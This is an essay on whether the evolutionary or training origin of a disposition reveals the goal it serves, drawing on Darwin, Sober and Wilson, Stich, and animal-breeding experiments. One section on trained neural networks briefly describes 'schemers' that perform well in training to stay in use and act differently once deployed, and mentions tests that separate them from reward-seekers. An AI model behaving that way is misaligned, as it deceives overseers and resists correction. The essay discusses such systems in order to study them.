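# Whether explaining how a trained disposition arose tells us what goal it serves

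## What does it mean to ask whether a disposition's origin fixes its goal?

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way. Some dispositions exist because of their past effects. Natural selection preserves inherited tendencies that leave their bearers with more descendants, and training an AI system strengthens whatever in the system led to behaviour that scored well. A *selection explanation* accounts for a disposition by naming the effect that selection or training favoured. A further question is whether we can also learn from it what the agent wants. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, raised this question about humans in his 1995 Mind & Life Institute talk, *How are Biological Evolution and Psychological Altruism Related?*, which asked whether the evolution of our minds shows anything about whether people are egoists.

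Consider a woman in a small band of foragers. When another member comes home with nothing, she hands over part of her own food, and she has done so every time. She has this tendency because sharing kept ancestral bands alive through bad seasons, and so the tendency spread. (Models of how helping evolves show when this can happen; take it here as given.)

She may share because she wants the band to do well, its approval, relief from the distress that a hungry face causes her, or the larger portion that sharers receive at the next kill. Or she may have no goal, and seeing a hungry face simply triggers the sharing. The psychologists Batson and Shaw (1991) list similar rival motives for giving up a place in a rescue craft: escape from the guilt and shame of letting others die, the admiration of those left behind, or a reward in the afterlife.

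Suppose four things were true on every past occasion: the whole band was watching, the woman got her larger portion afterwards, the hungry member stayed by the same fire all evening, and the trouble was lack of food. The table gives her behaviour on those occasions and in four new situations that each change only one of these conditions.

| What she is after | Past occasions | Nobody will ever know, but the larger portion still comes | Everyone sees, but the larger portion no longer comes | She can walk away and forget | A member lies trapped under a fallen shelter |
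|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The band's welfare | helps | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Approval | helps | does not | helps | helps | helps |
| Reward (the larger portion) | helps | helps | does not | helps | helps |
| Relief from her own distress | helps | helps | helps | does not | helps |
| Nothing: a habit of handing over food | helps | helps | helps | helps | does not |

Five different agents would have left the same record, so we need the new situations to tell them apart. Each situation separates one motive from all the others: secrecy separates approval, an end to payment separates reward, an easy exit separates distress, and the fallen shelter separates habit. Since the welfare row never changes, these four situations cover all ten pairs. The entries assume a single motive at full strength. A real person could have several, in which case secrecy might make her only a little less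 generous.

Social psychologists have created two of these situations in experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes work by Daniel Batson and his associates in which students read notes from a lonely first-year student, "Janet Arnold", and then unexpectedly got a chance to befriend her. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody, including Janet, would know if they refused. The students who had imagined her feelings offered her more time than those who had read objectively, whether or not anyone would know, which counts against fear of disapproval as the explanation.

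In another experiment, students watched "Elaine" apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave if they refused; others would have to watch eight more trials. Students who felt for Elaine tended to volunteer even when they could leave. But a student who feels for Elaine may expect to keep remembering her after leaving. Leaving would then bring no relief, so an egoist would help too. This is why the table includes the words "and forget", a condition that is hard to arrange in a laboratory.

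### Why a disposition exists and how it works

Biologists have a standard way to separate the woman's ancestry from her motives. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished *proximate* from *ultimate* causes, using bird migration as his example. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) returns to that example. A proximate cause is an immediate influence on the trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in the bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical and usually involves natural selection, such as some advantage that migrating brought. Mayr thought that a biologist needs both accounts, and that many heated arguments over the "cause" of a behaviour arose because one side meant the proximate cause and the other meant the ultimate one.

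In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, made a finer division than Mayr's, listing four problems: causation, survival value, evolution, and ontogeny (how the behaviour develops within one life). Survival value and evolution are ultimate questions in Mayr's sense, while causation and ontogeny are proximate ones. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) simplifies the distinction: ultimate explanations cover why a behaviour exists, and proximate explanations cover how it works.

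An ultimate explanation, in Mayr's sense, is a selection explanation when it cites selection. The *proximate mechanism* is whatever inside the organism or machine produces the behaviour now. Each row of the table sketches a different one. "Sharing kept bands alive" explains why the woman has one of these mechanisms but does not identify which one.

People easily confuse how a disposition arose with what goal it serves. In 1971 Robert Trivers explained some helping between non-relatives by the favours that helpers later get back. The returned favours explain why the disposition to help spread, but it could have spread through agents who never thought about them. So the explanation doesn't show that helpers act for the sake of the returned favour and are therefore not really altruistic, though Trivers himself was tempted by that conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's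 *Biological Altruism*.

Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes is less sharp than his example of bird migration suggests. Laland and colleagues point out that migration is a response to seasons, and birds do not change the seasons by migrating. The peacock's tail is harder to fit into the distinction, because peahens' preferences drove its evolution, and those preferences are themselves a proximate mechanism that evolved along with the tail. Something similar may hold in the foraging band. If members chose sharers as partners, their approval was part of what favoured sharing, and a full selection explanation has to include it. But including the approval that others gave does not settle whether the woman wants it.

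### Two senses of altruism, and two kinds of desire

The word "altruism" can cause the same confusion, because biologists and philosophers use it for different things. *Evolutionary altruism* is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. *Psychological altruism* is acting from a desire for another's well-being for its own sake. A sterile worker ant who spends her life tending the queen's young is an evolutionary altruist, though she presumably has no intentions. A father who wants his daughter to thrive for her own sake is a psychological altruist, but his care typically raises his own fitness, so it is not evolutionary altruism.

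The ant example counts fitness as an individual's own expected offspring. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) prefers *inclusive fitness*, which also counts gene copies that the organism passes on through relatives. By that measure, much help to close kin is no longer evolutionary altruism even if it reduces the helper's own expected offspring, and the ant may no longer qualify. The choice of measure doesn't change the father's case or Stich's general point that neither kind of altruism entails the other. Whether the forager is an evolutionary altruist depends on whether those larger portions bring her a net gain in fitness over her lifetime. Every row of the table is logically possible either way.

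In the account that Stich uses, practical reasoning is a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce a further desire. If the forager wants approval and believes that feeding the hungry will win it, she comes to want the hungry member fed. That desire is *instrumental*, meaning that she holds it only because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. Some desires must arise in another way, or there would be an infinite regress. These are *intrinsic* desires, for things a person wants for their own sake. (Stich calls them "ultimate desires", but they are unrelated to Mayr's ultimate causes.) So in four of the five rows the woman may sincerely want the hungry member to eat. Only in the first is she moved by an intrinsic desire for the good of others, and she might not be able to tell which row she is in.

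The disposition in the habit row involves no desire. In *The Ways of Altruism*, the philosophers Piccinini and Schulz (2018) hold that a desire must represent a goal or state of affairs to pursue, even if it is only an urge to help a particular person now. Reflexes and fixed action patterns trigger behaviour without representing any goal, so Piccinini and Schulz count them as neither altruistic nor egoistic. Their example is a cow whose milk-ejection reflex gives us milk.

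Piccinini and Schulz also think a theory of altruism should classify desires by both their content, meaning what they are desires for, and their source. Suppose the forager wants others to be well, for its own sake, because she was rewarded for wanting it as a child. They would call her desire altruistic in content and egoistically produced, since reward-based learning very plausibly evolved for the learner's own benefit. They still count it as a form of altruism. A stricter philosopher could refuse to use that word, but the content of her desire, which is what the present question is about, would be the same.

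### The same puzzle in a trained machine

We can now replace the woman with a program that steers one character in a simulated band. The program is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers that turns an input (the scene in front of the character) into an output (the character's next move). Its developers do not write a goal into those numbers but set them by training, a long series of small adjustments guided by a standard called the *training objective*.

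Developers can train the program on recordings of human players who shared food. The program sees a scene from a recording and guesses the player's next move. A formula measures how far the guess is from the recorded move, and the training procedure slightly adjusts each of the program's numbers to bring the guess closer. After enough scenes, the program shares where the players shared. The training objective is to match the recorded moves. It does not refer to hunger or approval, and the recordings do not show why the players shared.

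The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from reward instead of recordings. The program plays, and a scoring rule awards points, say one for each band member alive at nightfall. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the moves that led to high scores more likely. The points are an input to the training procedure, and the program need not represent them, just as the forager needs no concept of fitness. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, treats this as a form of selection in which reward strengthens the internal patterns that produced well-scored behaviour and weakens others.

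A *learned goal* is what the trained system is disposed to bring about across situations, including ones it didn't meet in training. The program's goal might be the band's survival or the points, or the program might have only a routine of walking to hungry characters and dropping food. A goal in this sense need not involve anything like human desire. The essay defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it "believes" will lead to some outcome. It offers this only as a description that helps predict behaviour, without claiming that any part of the machine corresponds to a belief.

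The essay describes systems that seek reward, systems with a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn full marks, and a third candidate that the table lacks. These are *schemers*, which have some unrelated long-term aim and perform well in training because good performance keeps them in use. The human counterpart would be a forager who cares nothing for the band but needs its protection until spring. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that all three can behave identically during training and then act very differently once deployed. An "honest test", in which developers credibly offer high reward for an act they do not want, would distinguish some of them. A reward-seeker takes the offer even though it knows the developers will then try to train that tendency out of it, whereas a system that wants to keep its influence declines.

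### The whole history and the part that selection favoured

In one sense, origin obviously settles the goal. The forager's complete causal history, down to each mutation in her line, each meal and each word her mother said to her, produced her exactly as she is, with the motives she has. The same is true of the program. Its complete history contains the random starting values of its adjustable numbers, the order of the scenes and every adjustment. An engineer who repeated all of it exactly would get the same program, with whatever goal it has. This holds even if, as some theories of content claim, what a desire is about depends partly on the past, because the complete history includes that past.

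None of this helps anyone who wants to know the goal, because the complete history contains the answer only by containing everything. A selection explanation includes only the effect that selection or training favoured (sharing kept the band alive, deliveries earned points). It leaves out details such as which mutation arose first or what values training started from. Two foragers could therefore share a selection explanation but have different complete histories. In one forager's lineage, the variant that made people share might have worked by making them care about others, and in the other's, by making them crave praise. The same is true of two training runs with the same objective but different starting values.

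The boundary between a disposition's origin and its goal is easy to blur, because a description of what selection favoured can always include a motive. "Selection favoured sharing" leaves the motive open, but "selection favoured concern for the band" specifies it. Anyone who starts from the second description needs separate grounds for choosing it over "selection favoured a craving for praise".

### Three possible answers

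On one view, the selection explanation, in this restricted sense, determines the goal. Any two agents whose dispositions have the same selection explanation would then have the same goal, and a single such pair with different goals would refute the claim. Some who hold this view mean that the explanation is decisive evidence of the goal. Others make the stronger claim that a desire is about the band's welfare *because* of what selection favoured it for, so that the history is part of what makes the goal what it is.

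Another answer is that a disposition's origin rules out some candidate goals, or makes them less likely, but leaves several possible. A forager who wanted the band to starve this winter is unlikely to have descended from a long line of reliable sharers, but one who craves approval easily could have. Even this inference requires some care, because an agent with a hostile aim, like the schemer, can help for as long as helping serves that aim.

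The last answer is that the origin gives no information about the goal. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that the origin does not fully determine the goal, so some notation helps. Let *E* be the selection explanation, *B* what observers already know about the agent's behaviour, and *G* any candidate goal. If the origin determines the goal, then P(*G* | *E*, *B*) = 1 for one candidate. If it narrows the candidates, *E* changes the probability of at least one but makes none certain. If it gives no information, then P(*G* | *E*, *B*) = P(*G* | *B*) for every candidate.

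*B* is needed because "selection favoured sharing" already suggests that the woman shares, and that alone would shift the odds. Someone who has watched her share food for twenty years already knows that she does. The dispute is over whether learning why the tendency spread gives that person any reason to revise their view of what she wants.

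## What do evolutionary accounts of the moral sense explain?

The story of the forager relied on the assumption that a habit of giving food away could spread, even though each gift leaves the giver with less food. Evolutionary accounts of the moral sense try to explain how. The moral sense includes a readiness to help others, feelings such as guilt and indignation, and the judgement that some acts are right and others wrong. In each account, some of these traits became more common because they brought a benefit. The accounts differ mainly in who benefited: the group, the helper's relatives or the helper herself.

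### Darwin's tribes

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), imagined two tribes competing in the same country. If one had more members who were brave, sympathetic and loyal, always ready to warn and defend each other, it would conquer the other and spread. Over many such contests, these qualities would become more common in the world because they benefit the tribe.

Darwin saw a problem with this. Within a tribe, the bravest men die more often in war, so they probably leave fewer children than selfish men do. How, then, did any tribe come to have many brave members in the first place? He suggested two further influences. As people became better at thinking ahead, they learned that those who help usually get help in return. From this "low motive" they could acquire a habit of helping, which in turn strengthened their sympathy. Darwin gave more weight to praise and blame. A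 man with no deep urge to sacrifice himself might still do so for glory, and his example might do the tribe more good than any children he could have had. (Darwin also thought that children tend to inherit their ancestors' long-practised habits, an idea that biologists later gave up.)

Competition between tribes cannot explain how helpers first became common within a tribe, so Darwin needed other influences too, as the philosopher Rosas (2007) argues in *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma*. Darwin's account therefore contains three motives for the same conduct, any of which could help a tribe win its wars: sympathy, the hope of help in return and the love of glory.

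When Darwin did take up a question of motive, he used a different kind of evidence. Adam Smith and Alexander Bain had held that the sight of suffering revives memories of our own pain, and that we help others to relieve the distress those memories cause us. This is the motive in the distress row of the forager's table. Darwin objected that we feel far more sympathy for someone we love than for someone who means nothing to us, although the sight of suffering should revive the same memories in both cases. An egoist could answer that a loved one's pain distresses us more. Both the objection and the answer are claims about how sympathy works now. Darwin also doubted that every action aims at pleasure or relief from pain, since a caged squirrel will pat nuts it cannot eat as if to bury them.

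### Helpers can lose in every group and still spread

Darwin's problem has an arithmetical answer. Suppose there are two bands of 100 people, one with 20 helpers and the other with 80. Without any help, everyone would have 10 offspring, an unrealistic number that keeps the sums simple. Each helper has 1 fewer because of what she gives away, but her help adds 5 offspring in total, spread equally among the other 99 members of her band. Offspring take after their parents.

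| | Band with 20 helpers | Band with 80 helpers | Both bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per helper | 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 ≈ 9.96 | 10 − 1 + 5 × 79/99 ≈ 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-helper | 10 + 5 × 20/99 ≈ 11.01 | 10 + 5 × 80/99 ≈ 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Helpers' share among parents | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Helpers' share among offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

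In each band, a helper has about 1.05 fewer offspring than a non-helper, because helping reduces her own reproduction and she cannot receive her own help, so the helpers' share falls in both bands. But the band with 80 helpers produces 1,320 of the 2,400 children, and most of those are helpers, so the helpers' share of the whole population rises from 50% to about 51.6%.

Each helper is still an evolutionary altruist in terms of individual fitness, since she would have had one more child if she had kept her food. Helpers do better than non-helpers on average only because they tend to live among other helpers.

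If the two bands stayed separate, the helpers' share of each would fall until none were left. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson avoid this in their book *Unto Others* with a model in which the groups dissolve into one large population and new groups form, as Philip Kitcher explained in a 1998 review for the London Review of Books. This works only if the new groups again differ in their number of helpers. If both bands had 50 helpers, the helpers' share would drop to 47.8% in one generation.

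Kinship is one reason helpers might live among other helpers. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a tendency to help can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene variants. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose that by feeding her sister, the forager has 1 fewer expected child and her sister has 3 more. Then *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so helping raises the forager's inclusive fitness. For a first cousin, *rb* would be only 0.375, and the tendency would not spread.

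Hamilton's rule also gives the right answer for the two bands. On average, 67 of a helper's 99 companions are helpers, compared with 32 of a non-helper's. The difference, 35/99 or about 0.35, serves as *r* in the rule. Multiplying it by the benefit of 5 gives about 1.77, which exceeds the cost of 1.

Selecting quail for body weight worked better when the birds lived with relatives. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) bred birds for weight at 43 days, keeping some in cages of 16 birds with the same father and others in cages where no two birds came from the same family. Quail fight and sometimes kill each other, and a dead bird counted as weighing nothing, so a violent bird in a family cage lowered its own relatives' scores. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and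 by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Death rates were 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

If Hamilton's rule and the two-band sum describe the same process, it is unclear whom the helping is for. Sober and Wilson hold that group selection is what really happens in cases of evolutionary altruism. Kitcher disagrees in the London Review of Books, pointing out that biologists can usually describe one process as competition between groups, between individuals in different social environments, or between genes, with the same results. If he is right, inferring a helper's goal from the benefit would make that goal the good of her band, her own reproduction or the spread of her genes, depending on which description a biologist prefers.

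Migration weakens selection between groups. Suppose that before anyone has children, 20 random people from each band move to the other. Four helpers leave the first band and 16 arrive, so the bands now have 32 and 68 helpers. Once people have children, the helpers' overall share falls from 50% to 49.2%. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, argue that differences in customs can survive this mixing even when genetic differences cannot. If newcomers take up the habits of the band they join, the bands stay at 20 and 80 helpers however many people move. Groups with useful customs may then conquer other groups, attract more members or be copied by them. In this process, called *cultural group selection*, the benefit again goes to the group. Over a long period, life under such customs could also favour people who inherit a readiness to learn rules and feel ashamed of breaking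 them.

Evolutionary accounts more easily explain why people have rules than which rules they have. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) presents a model in which almost any rule can persist, including one that does the group no good, if people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Competition between groups may later eliminate the worst rules, but several good ones could remain.

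### Helping that pays the helper back

Other accounts, such as Trivers's account of reciprocity, do not require competition between groups, because the helper gains in the end. If the helper loses 1 unit by giving and gains 3 from a returned favour, the helper gains on average whenever the chance of a return exceeds one third. But others may take the favour and not return it. Trivers therefore wanted to explain friendship, gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats as well as the helping itself. In his view, these feelings keep the exchange going and protect people from exploitation.

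Trivers described such models as "designed to take the altruism out of altruism". That sounds like a claim about motives, but Rosas reads it as a claim about reproduction, namely that the helper suffers no net loss. In the same paper Trivers suggested that people distrust those who help without generosity or guilt, because such helpers may cheat when it suits them. He clearly didn't think that everyone who returns a favour has calculated its value. (Whether this distrust would make real concern for others spread is a further question.)

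*A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber, 2013) starts from how people choose partners. If two hunters together bring home 10 kilograms of meat and there are many equally skilled partners to choose from, a hunter who insists on keeping 7 kilograms gives the other a reason to leave for someone who will split the catch evenly. A hunter who always gives most of the catch away has plenty of partners but little food. When changing partners is easy, an even split lasts, though a hunter who regularly contributes more can expect a larger share. The benefit of sharing fairly is access to good partners. Unlike a general account of helping, this explains why so much of morality concerns fair shares and so little of it demands unlimited sacrifice.

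Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, gives a longer account in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016). Early humans came to depend on foraging together, so each had a stake in keeping good partners alive and well. Later, when people lived in larger cultural groups, they turned their standards for partners into norms for everyone. In this account too, cooperating benefits the people who do it. But a hunter who cares about fairness and one who only cares about looking fair will do equally well as long as their partners cannot tell them apart.

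### Two experiments that selected on group results

All of these accounts concern a past that nobody can rerun, but breeders can come close with animals. They choose a group-level result, breed from the groups that achieve it, and then examine the animals to see how they produce it.

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, tested selection between populations of flour beetles. He kept many separate populations and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment the largest populations founded the next set, and in another the smallest ones did. In a control series, selection among the beetles within each population alone reduced the average from over 200 adults to near 50. Selection between populations still had a large effect, and at times the selected populations differed from the controls by more than 200%.

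Wade's populations selected for small size differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. In some the beetles laid fewer eggs, in others they took longer to develop, and in others they ate more of the young. Wade saw these differences only when he looked at each population separately instead of averaging across them. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (2025) recounts that before the mid-1960s, biologists often explained traits by the good of the group, and some supposed that a species might lower its own reproduction in anticipation of scarcity. On that view, beetles throughout the small populations should have restrained their breeding, but they laid fewer eggs in only some of them.

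So one selection criterion produced several proximate mechanisms in the same species and laboratory. Someone who knew only that Wade had selected for small populations could not have said whether a given population was small because of low fertility or cannibalism. The forager's table was a hypothetical example of a selection explanation that does not identify the mechanism. Wade's experiment is a real one, though it doesn't show what beetles want, if they want anything.

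Muir's hens are closer to the moral case because the change was in how they treated each other. Caged hens often peck one another, sometimes to death, and breeding from the best layers can make this worse. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) explains why. A hen's genes affect her own output and that of every cage-mate, so her total genetic contribution is *A*<sub>D</sub> + (*n* − 1)*A*<sub>S</sub>, where *A*<sub>D</sub> is the effect on herself, *A*<sub>S</sub> the effect on each companion and *n* the number of hens in the cage. Suppose a hen's genes add 20 eggs to her own total but lower the total of each of her eight companions by 5. She looks like an excellent layer, yet her genes reduce the cage's output by 20 eggs.

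Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, avoided this problem by selecting whole cages. Starting with White Leghorns in 1982, he housed each family of hens with the same father together and bred from all of a family or none of it. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Since each hen's daily rate of laying rose only from 52% to 68%, most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Unselected hens had a mortality of 9.1%, but Muir kept them in single cages, so these figures do not compare the two lines under the same crowding. But Muir and colleagues report that breeding from the best individuals in the same original stock made survival worse.

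David Sloan Wilson retells the experiment in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. He describes the hens bred from the best cages as peaceful and cooperative, and those bred from the best individual layers as "a nation of psychopaths". These vivid descriptions treat an effect on the cage as a character trait of the hen.

Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested the birds' behaviour after seven generations of selection. In cages of twelve, the selected hens fought less than hens of the unselected line they came from. In staged contests between pairs of birds, however, hens of the two lines did not differ. The selected males were more aggressive than the unselected males and tended to dominate them. Tests of fearfulness also mostly found no difference between the lines. Selection on the whole cage therefore reduced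 fighting in the crowded home cage, where fighting had lowered egg production and killed birds, but did not make the birds peaceful in general.

The pair contests count against a general loss of aggression, which narrows down the mechanism, but they provide little evidence about the hen's motive. A hen that leaves her companions alone may tolerate crowding better or react less to the usual triggers for pecking. Neither possibility requires her to want her companions to live, and no count of eggs or deaths could show that she does.

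### What the accounts leave open

The range is wider in humans because people also make moral judgements, which have content of their own. For each account, the table gives two motives and two moral rules that could have brought the same benefit. The examples are deliberately simple.

| Account | Benefit | Motives that could bring it | Rules that could bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's tribes | The tribe defeats its rivals | Love of comrades; love of glory | "Never desert a friend"; "Obey the chief" |
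| Kin selection | Relatives who carry the same genes have more offspring | Affection; discomfort at a relative's crying | "Family comes first"; "Care for those you grew up with" |
| Reciprocity | Others return the favour | Gratitude; calculation | "Repay kindness"; "Never remain in debt" |
| Partner choice | Good partners choose the helper | Wanting to be fair; wanting to look fair | "Share equally"; "Share according to work done" |
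| Cultural group selection | Groups with the custom grow or find imitators | Respect for the rule; fear of punishment | "Share every catch"; "Store a tenth for bad years" |

The two rules in the same row can lead to similar actions and still differ in content. Someone raised among her siblings would act the same way under "Family comes first" as under "Care for those you grew up with", but someone raised by strangers would not.

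The history of a moral sense may still bear on its content. Darwin thought a different history would have given us a different conscience. If people had grown up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that this reversed social duty. Darwin replied that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of their community.

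If Darwin is right, knowing a creature's social history should change what we expect it to think right. That supports the view that a disposition's origin narrows down the goals it might serve. But his example of people raised like hive bees also shows why a disposition's benefit is a poor guide to its exact content. The women would feel a duty to kill their brothers, which would benefit the hive, but they need not think about the hive's welfare.

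### Does the origin of a moral belief undermine it?

Each account in the table explains why people came to think that they ought to share, and none of these explanations depends on whether that judgement is true. Some philosophers take this as a reason to doubt moral beliefs, or at least one view of what makes them true. Their arguments are known as *evolutionary debunking arguments*.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Street starts by claiming that natural selection has strongly influenced our values. Realists must then say whether selection had anything to do with these independent truths. If it did not, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the right values. If realists reply that selection favoured ancestors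 who could detect the truth about value, Street thinks there is a better biological explanation. Ancestors who felt that they had reason to care for their children left more descendants because they cared for their children, and adding that they were right to do so explains nothing further. Street concludes that things can still be valuable, but that what is valuable depends on what we value, so realism is wrong.

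Richard Joyce reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you found out that your belief came from such a pill, you would have to stop relying on it until you found other evidence, even though it happens to be true. Joyce thinks that evolution has done something similar with our moral beliefs. We can explain why believing in duties was useful without assuming that any duties exist, but we can't explain why arithmetical beliefs were useful without assuming the arithmetic. If three lions are chasing you and two give up, the belief that one is left helps you because it's true.

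David Enoch replied on the realist's behalf in 2010. He argued that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection pushed our ancestors towards values that were at least roughly correct, because it pushed them towards values that helped them survive. The match between our values and the moral truth is then no coincidence, although selection never responded to moral truth as such. Critics can object that Enoch assumes a truth about value, that survival is good, when all such beliefs are in question. He can answer that we couldn't defend our eyesight either without relying on something we have seen. I think Enoch answers the charge that a match between selection and value would need a miracle, but he won't persuade someone who already doubts that survival is good.

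Both sides of this debate take the content of moral beliefs as given. If you learn that a pill gave you a belief about Napoleon, as in Joyce's example, the belief is still about Napoleon. Similarly, learning that "I ought to share" spread because sharing kept bands alive may weaken the forager's grounds for believing it, but her belief is still about what she ought to do. Using a belief's history to determine what it is about is a separate step, and it could work against the debunkers. If moral judgements were about cooperation because promoting cooperation was their function, "sharing is right" would mean roughly that sharing supports cooperation. Many such judgements would then be true, and ordinary observation could confirm them.

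## Does selection for helping others produce concern for others?

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson think we can learn something about what people want from evolution, even though helpers with different motives can leave equally many descendants. In *Unto Others* (1998) they argue that "natural selection is unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives". They are arguing against *psychological egoism*, the view that the only things people want for their own sake are benefits to themselves. Egoists accept that the forager may want the hungry member fed, but only as a means to some benefit to herself.

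Sober and Wilson focus on *hedonism*, the version of egoism in which people have only two intrinsic desires, to gain pleasure and to avoid pain. They chose it because they consider it the hardest version to refute. A hedonist can explain almost any sacrifice by the guilt it prevented or the satisfaction it brought.

### The argument from parental care

Sober and Wilson's example is a parent looking after a child. Parental care normally raises the parent's own fitness, so the argument doesn't depend on whether group selection works or evolutionary altruism exists. Human children need help for many years, and ancestral parents who failed to give it risked having no grandchildren. Sober and Wilson assume that desires lead people to care for their children, and that parents typically want their children to live and be healthy. They then ask whether this desire is intrinsic or instrumental.

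Suppose the forager's daughter has a fever and needs water from a distant stream. Evolution could have given the mother any of three sets of motives that would lead her to fetch it. She may want her daughter to be well for its own sake. She may want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel good when her daughter does well and bad when her daughter does badly. Or she may have both kinds of intrinsic desire, which Sober and Wilson call *pluralism*. Pluralism counts as psychological altruism because it includes an intrinsic desire for another's good.

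Sober and Wilson compare these designs in three respects. *Availability* is whether a design existed in an ancestral population, since selection can only spread a variant that somebody already has. *Reliability* is how regularly the design makes parents help when their children need it. *Energetic efficiency* is how little energy the body needs to build and run it. They see no reason to think that intrinsic concern for the child was less available than hedonism or needed more energy, so their argument depends on reliability.

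They argue that a longer causal chain fails more often. If the mother has an intrinsic desire to help, believing that her daughter is ill can move her to help directly. If she is a hedonist, the belief must first cause distress, and the distress must then move her to help. If each link works 95% of the time, the altruistic mother helps on 95% of occasions and the hedonist on 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A mother with both motives fails to help only when both routes fail. If the routes fail independently, she helps on 1 − (0.05 × 0.0975), or about 99.5% of occasions.

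These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the ranking. For example, if strong distress moved people to act 99% of the time and a calm wish only 90%, the hedonist would help on about 94% of occasions, despite the extra link, and the altruist on 90%.

### Stich's three models

Stich thought that Sober and Wilson's sketches of these designs left out too much psychology, so he drew more detailed ones. In all of them, the fever causes the mother to believe that her child needs help, and she concludes from her other beliefs that fetching water is the best way to help. She also has the desire "I do what will be most helpful for my child". That desire and her conclusion make her want to fetch water, and she does. The sketches differ in where the desire to be helpful comes from.

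| Model | The mother's intrinsic desire | What else makes her want to help |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | To do what will be most helpful for her child | Nothing else |
| Future-pain hedonism | To have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible | A belief that she will feel bad if she does not help |
| Current-pain hedonism | To have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible | Distress now, an awareness that it comes from her child's need, and a belief that helping will end it |

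A future-pain hedonist acts to avoid later pain and need not feel any now, like someone who pays a bill on time to avoid a fine. A current-pain hedonist is already in pain and wants it to stop, like the forager who shares to relieve her own distress.

Sober and Wilson aim their arguments at current-pain hedonism, though they think the same reasoning covers the other version. They first argue that the link between belief and feeling can fail, since a mother may realise that her daughter is ill but sometimes feel too little distress to act. Stich agrees that the link must sometimes fail, but replies that evolution has produced many systems with such a link. People who believe a tiger is near feel fear, and the fear makes them run. In principle, they could do without this link if they had an intrinsic desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, yet they still feel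 fear. Sober and Wilson do not explain why parental care should be different, as their argument requires.

The amount of feeling matters too. A hedonistic mother must get more pleasure from her child's health than from ice cream or a head massage, or she will neglect the child for them. Sober and Wilson say this may take "some tricky engineering". Stich answers that fear poses the same problem, since the sight of a tiger has to frighten people far more than the thought of stubbing a toe as they run away. He also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the reply that an altruistic mother's motives need careful adjustment as well, because her concern for her child must usually outweigh her many other intrinsic desires. Neither of these arguments from feeling applies to future-pain hedonism, which doesn't require the belief to cause present distress.

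Sober and Wilson also argue that pluralism would do better than hedonism alone because it has a backup, like the duplicate systems on a spacecraft. Stich points out that backups use resources and that evolution often does without them. Humans, for example, have no spare heart or liver. Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that a backup for parental care would have been worth the resources. It is also unclear why the backup should be altruistic. With the invented figures above, a mother with two independent hedonistic routes, one through present distress and one through expected guilt, would help on about 99% of occasions.

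### A belief that experience could remove

Stich takes another of Sober and Wilson's arguments much more seriously. Suppose the mother helps her daughter because she expects it to make her feel better, and it doesn't. If she learns from experience, they argue, she will be less inclined to help next time. A desire held as a means tends to fade once the means stops working, whereas an intrinsic desire for the child's welfare does not depend on whether helping makes the mother feel better.

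Stich corrects one step by pointing out that what the mother learns from the disappointment depends on what she blames for it. If she decides that water was the wrong remedy, she will try another and go on believing that real help would have relieved her. But he still thinks the argument shows a weakness in both forms of hedonism, because each relies on a belief that links helping to the parent's own feelings. That belief is about how the world works, so evidence or argument could remove it. The mother might notice that palm wine relieves her distress faster than nursing does, or an elder she respects might persuade her that parents who abandon a sick child are at peace within days.

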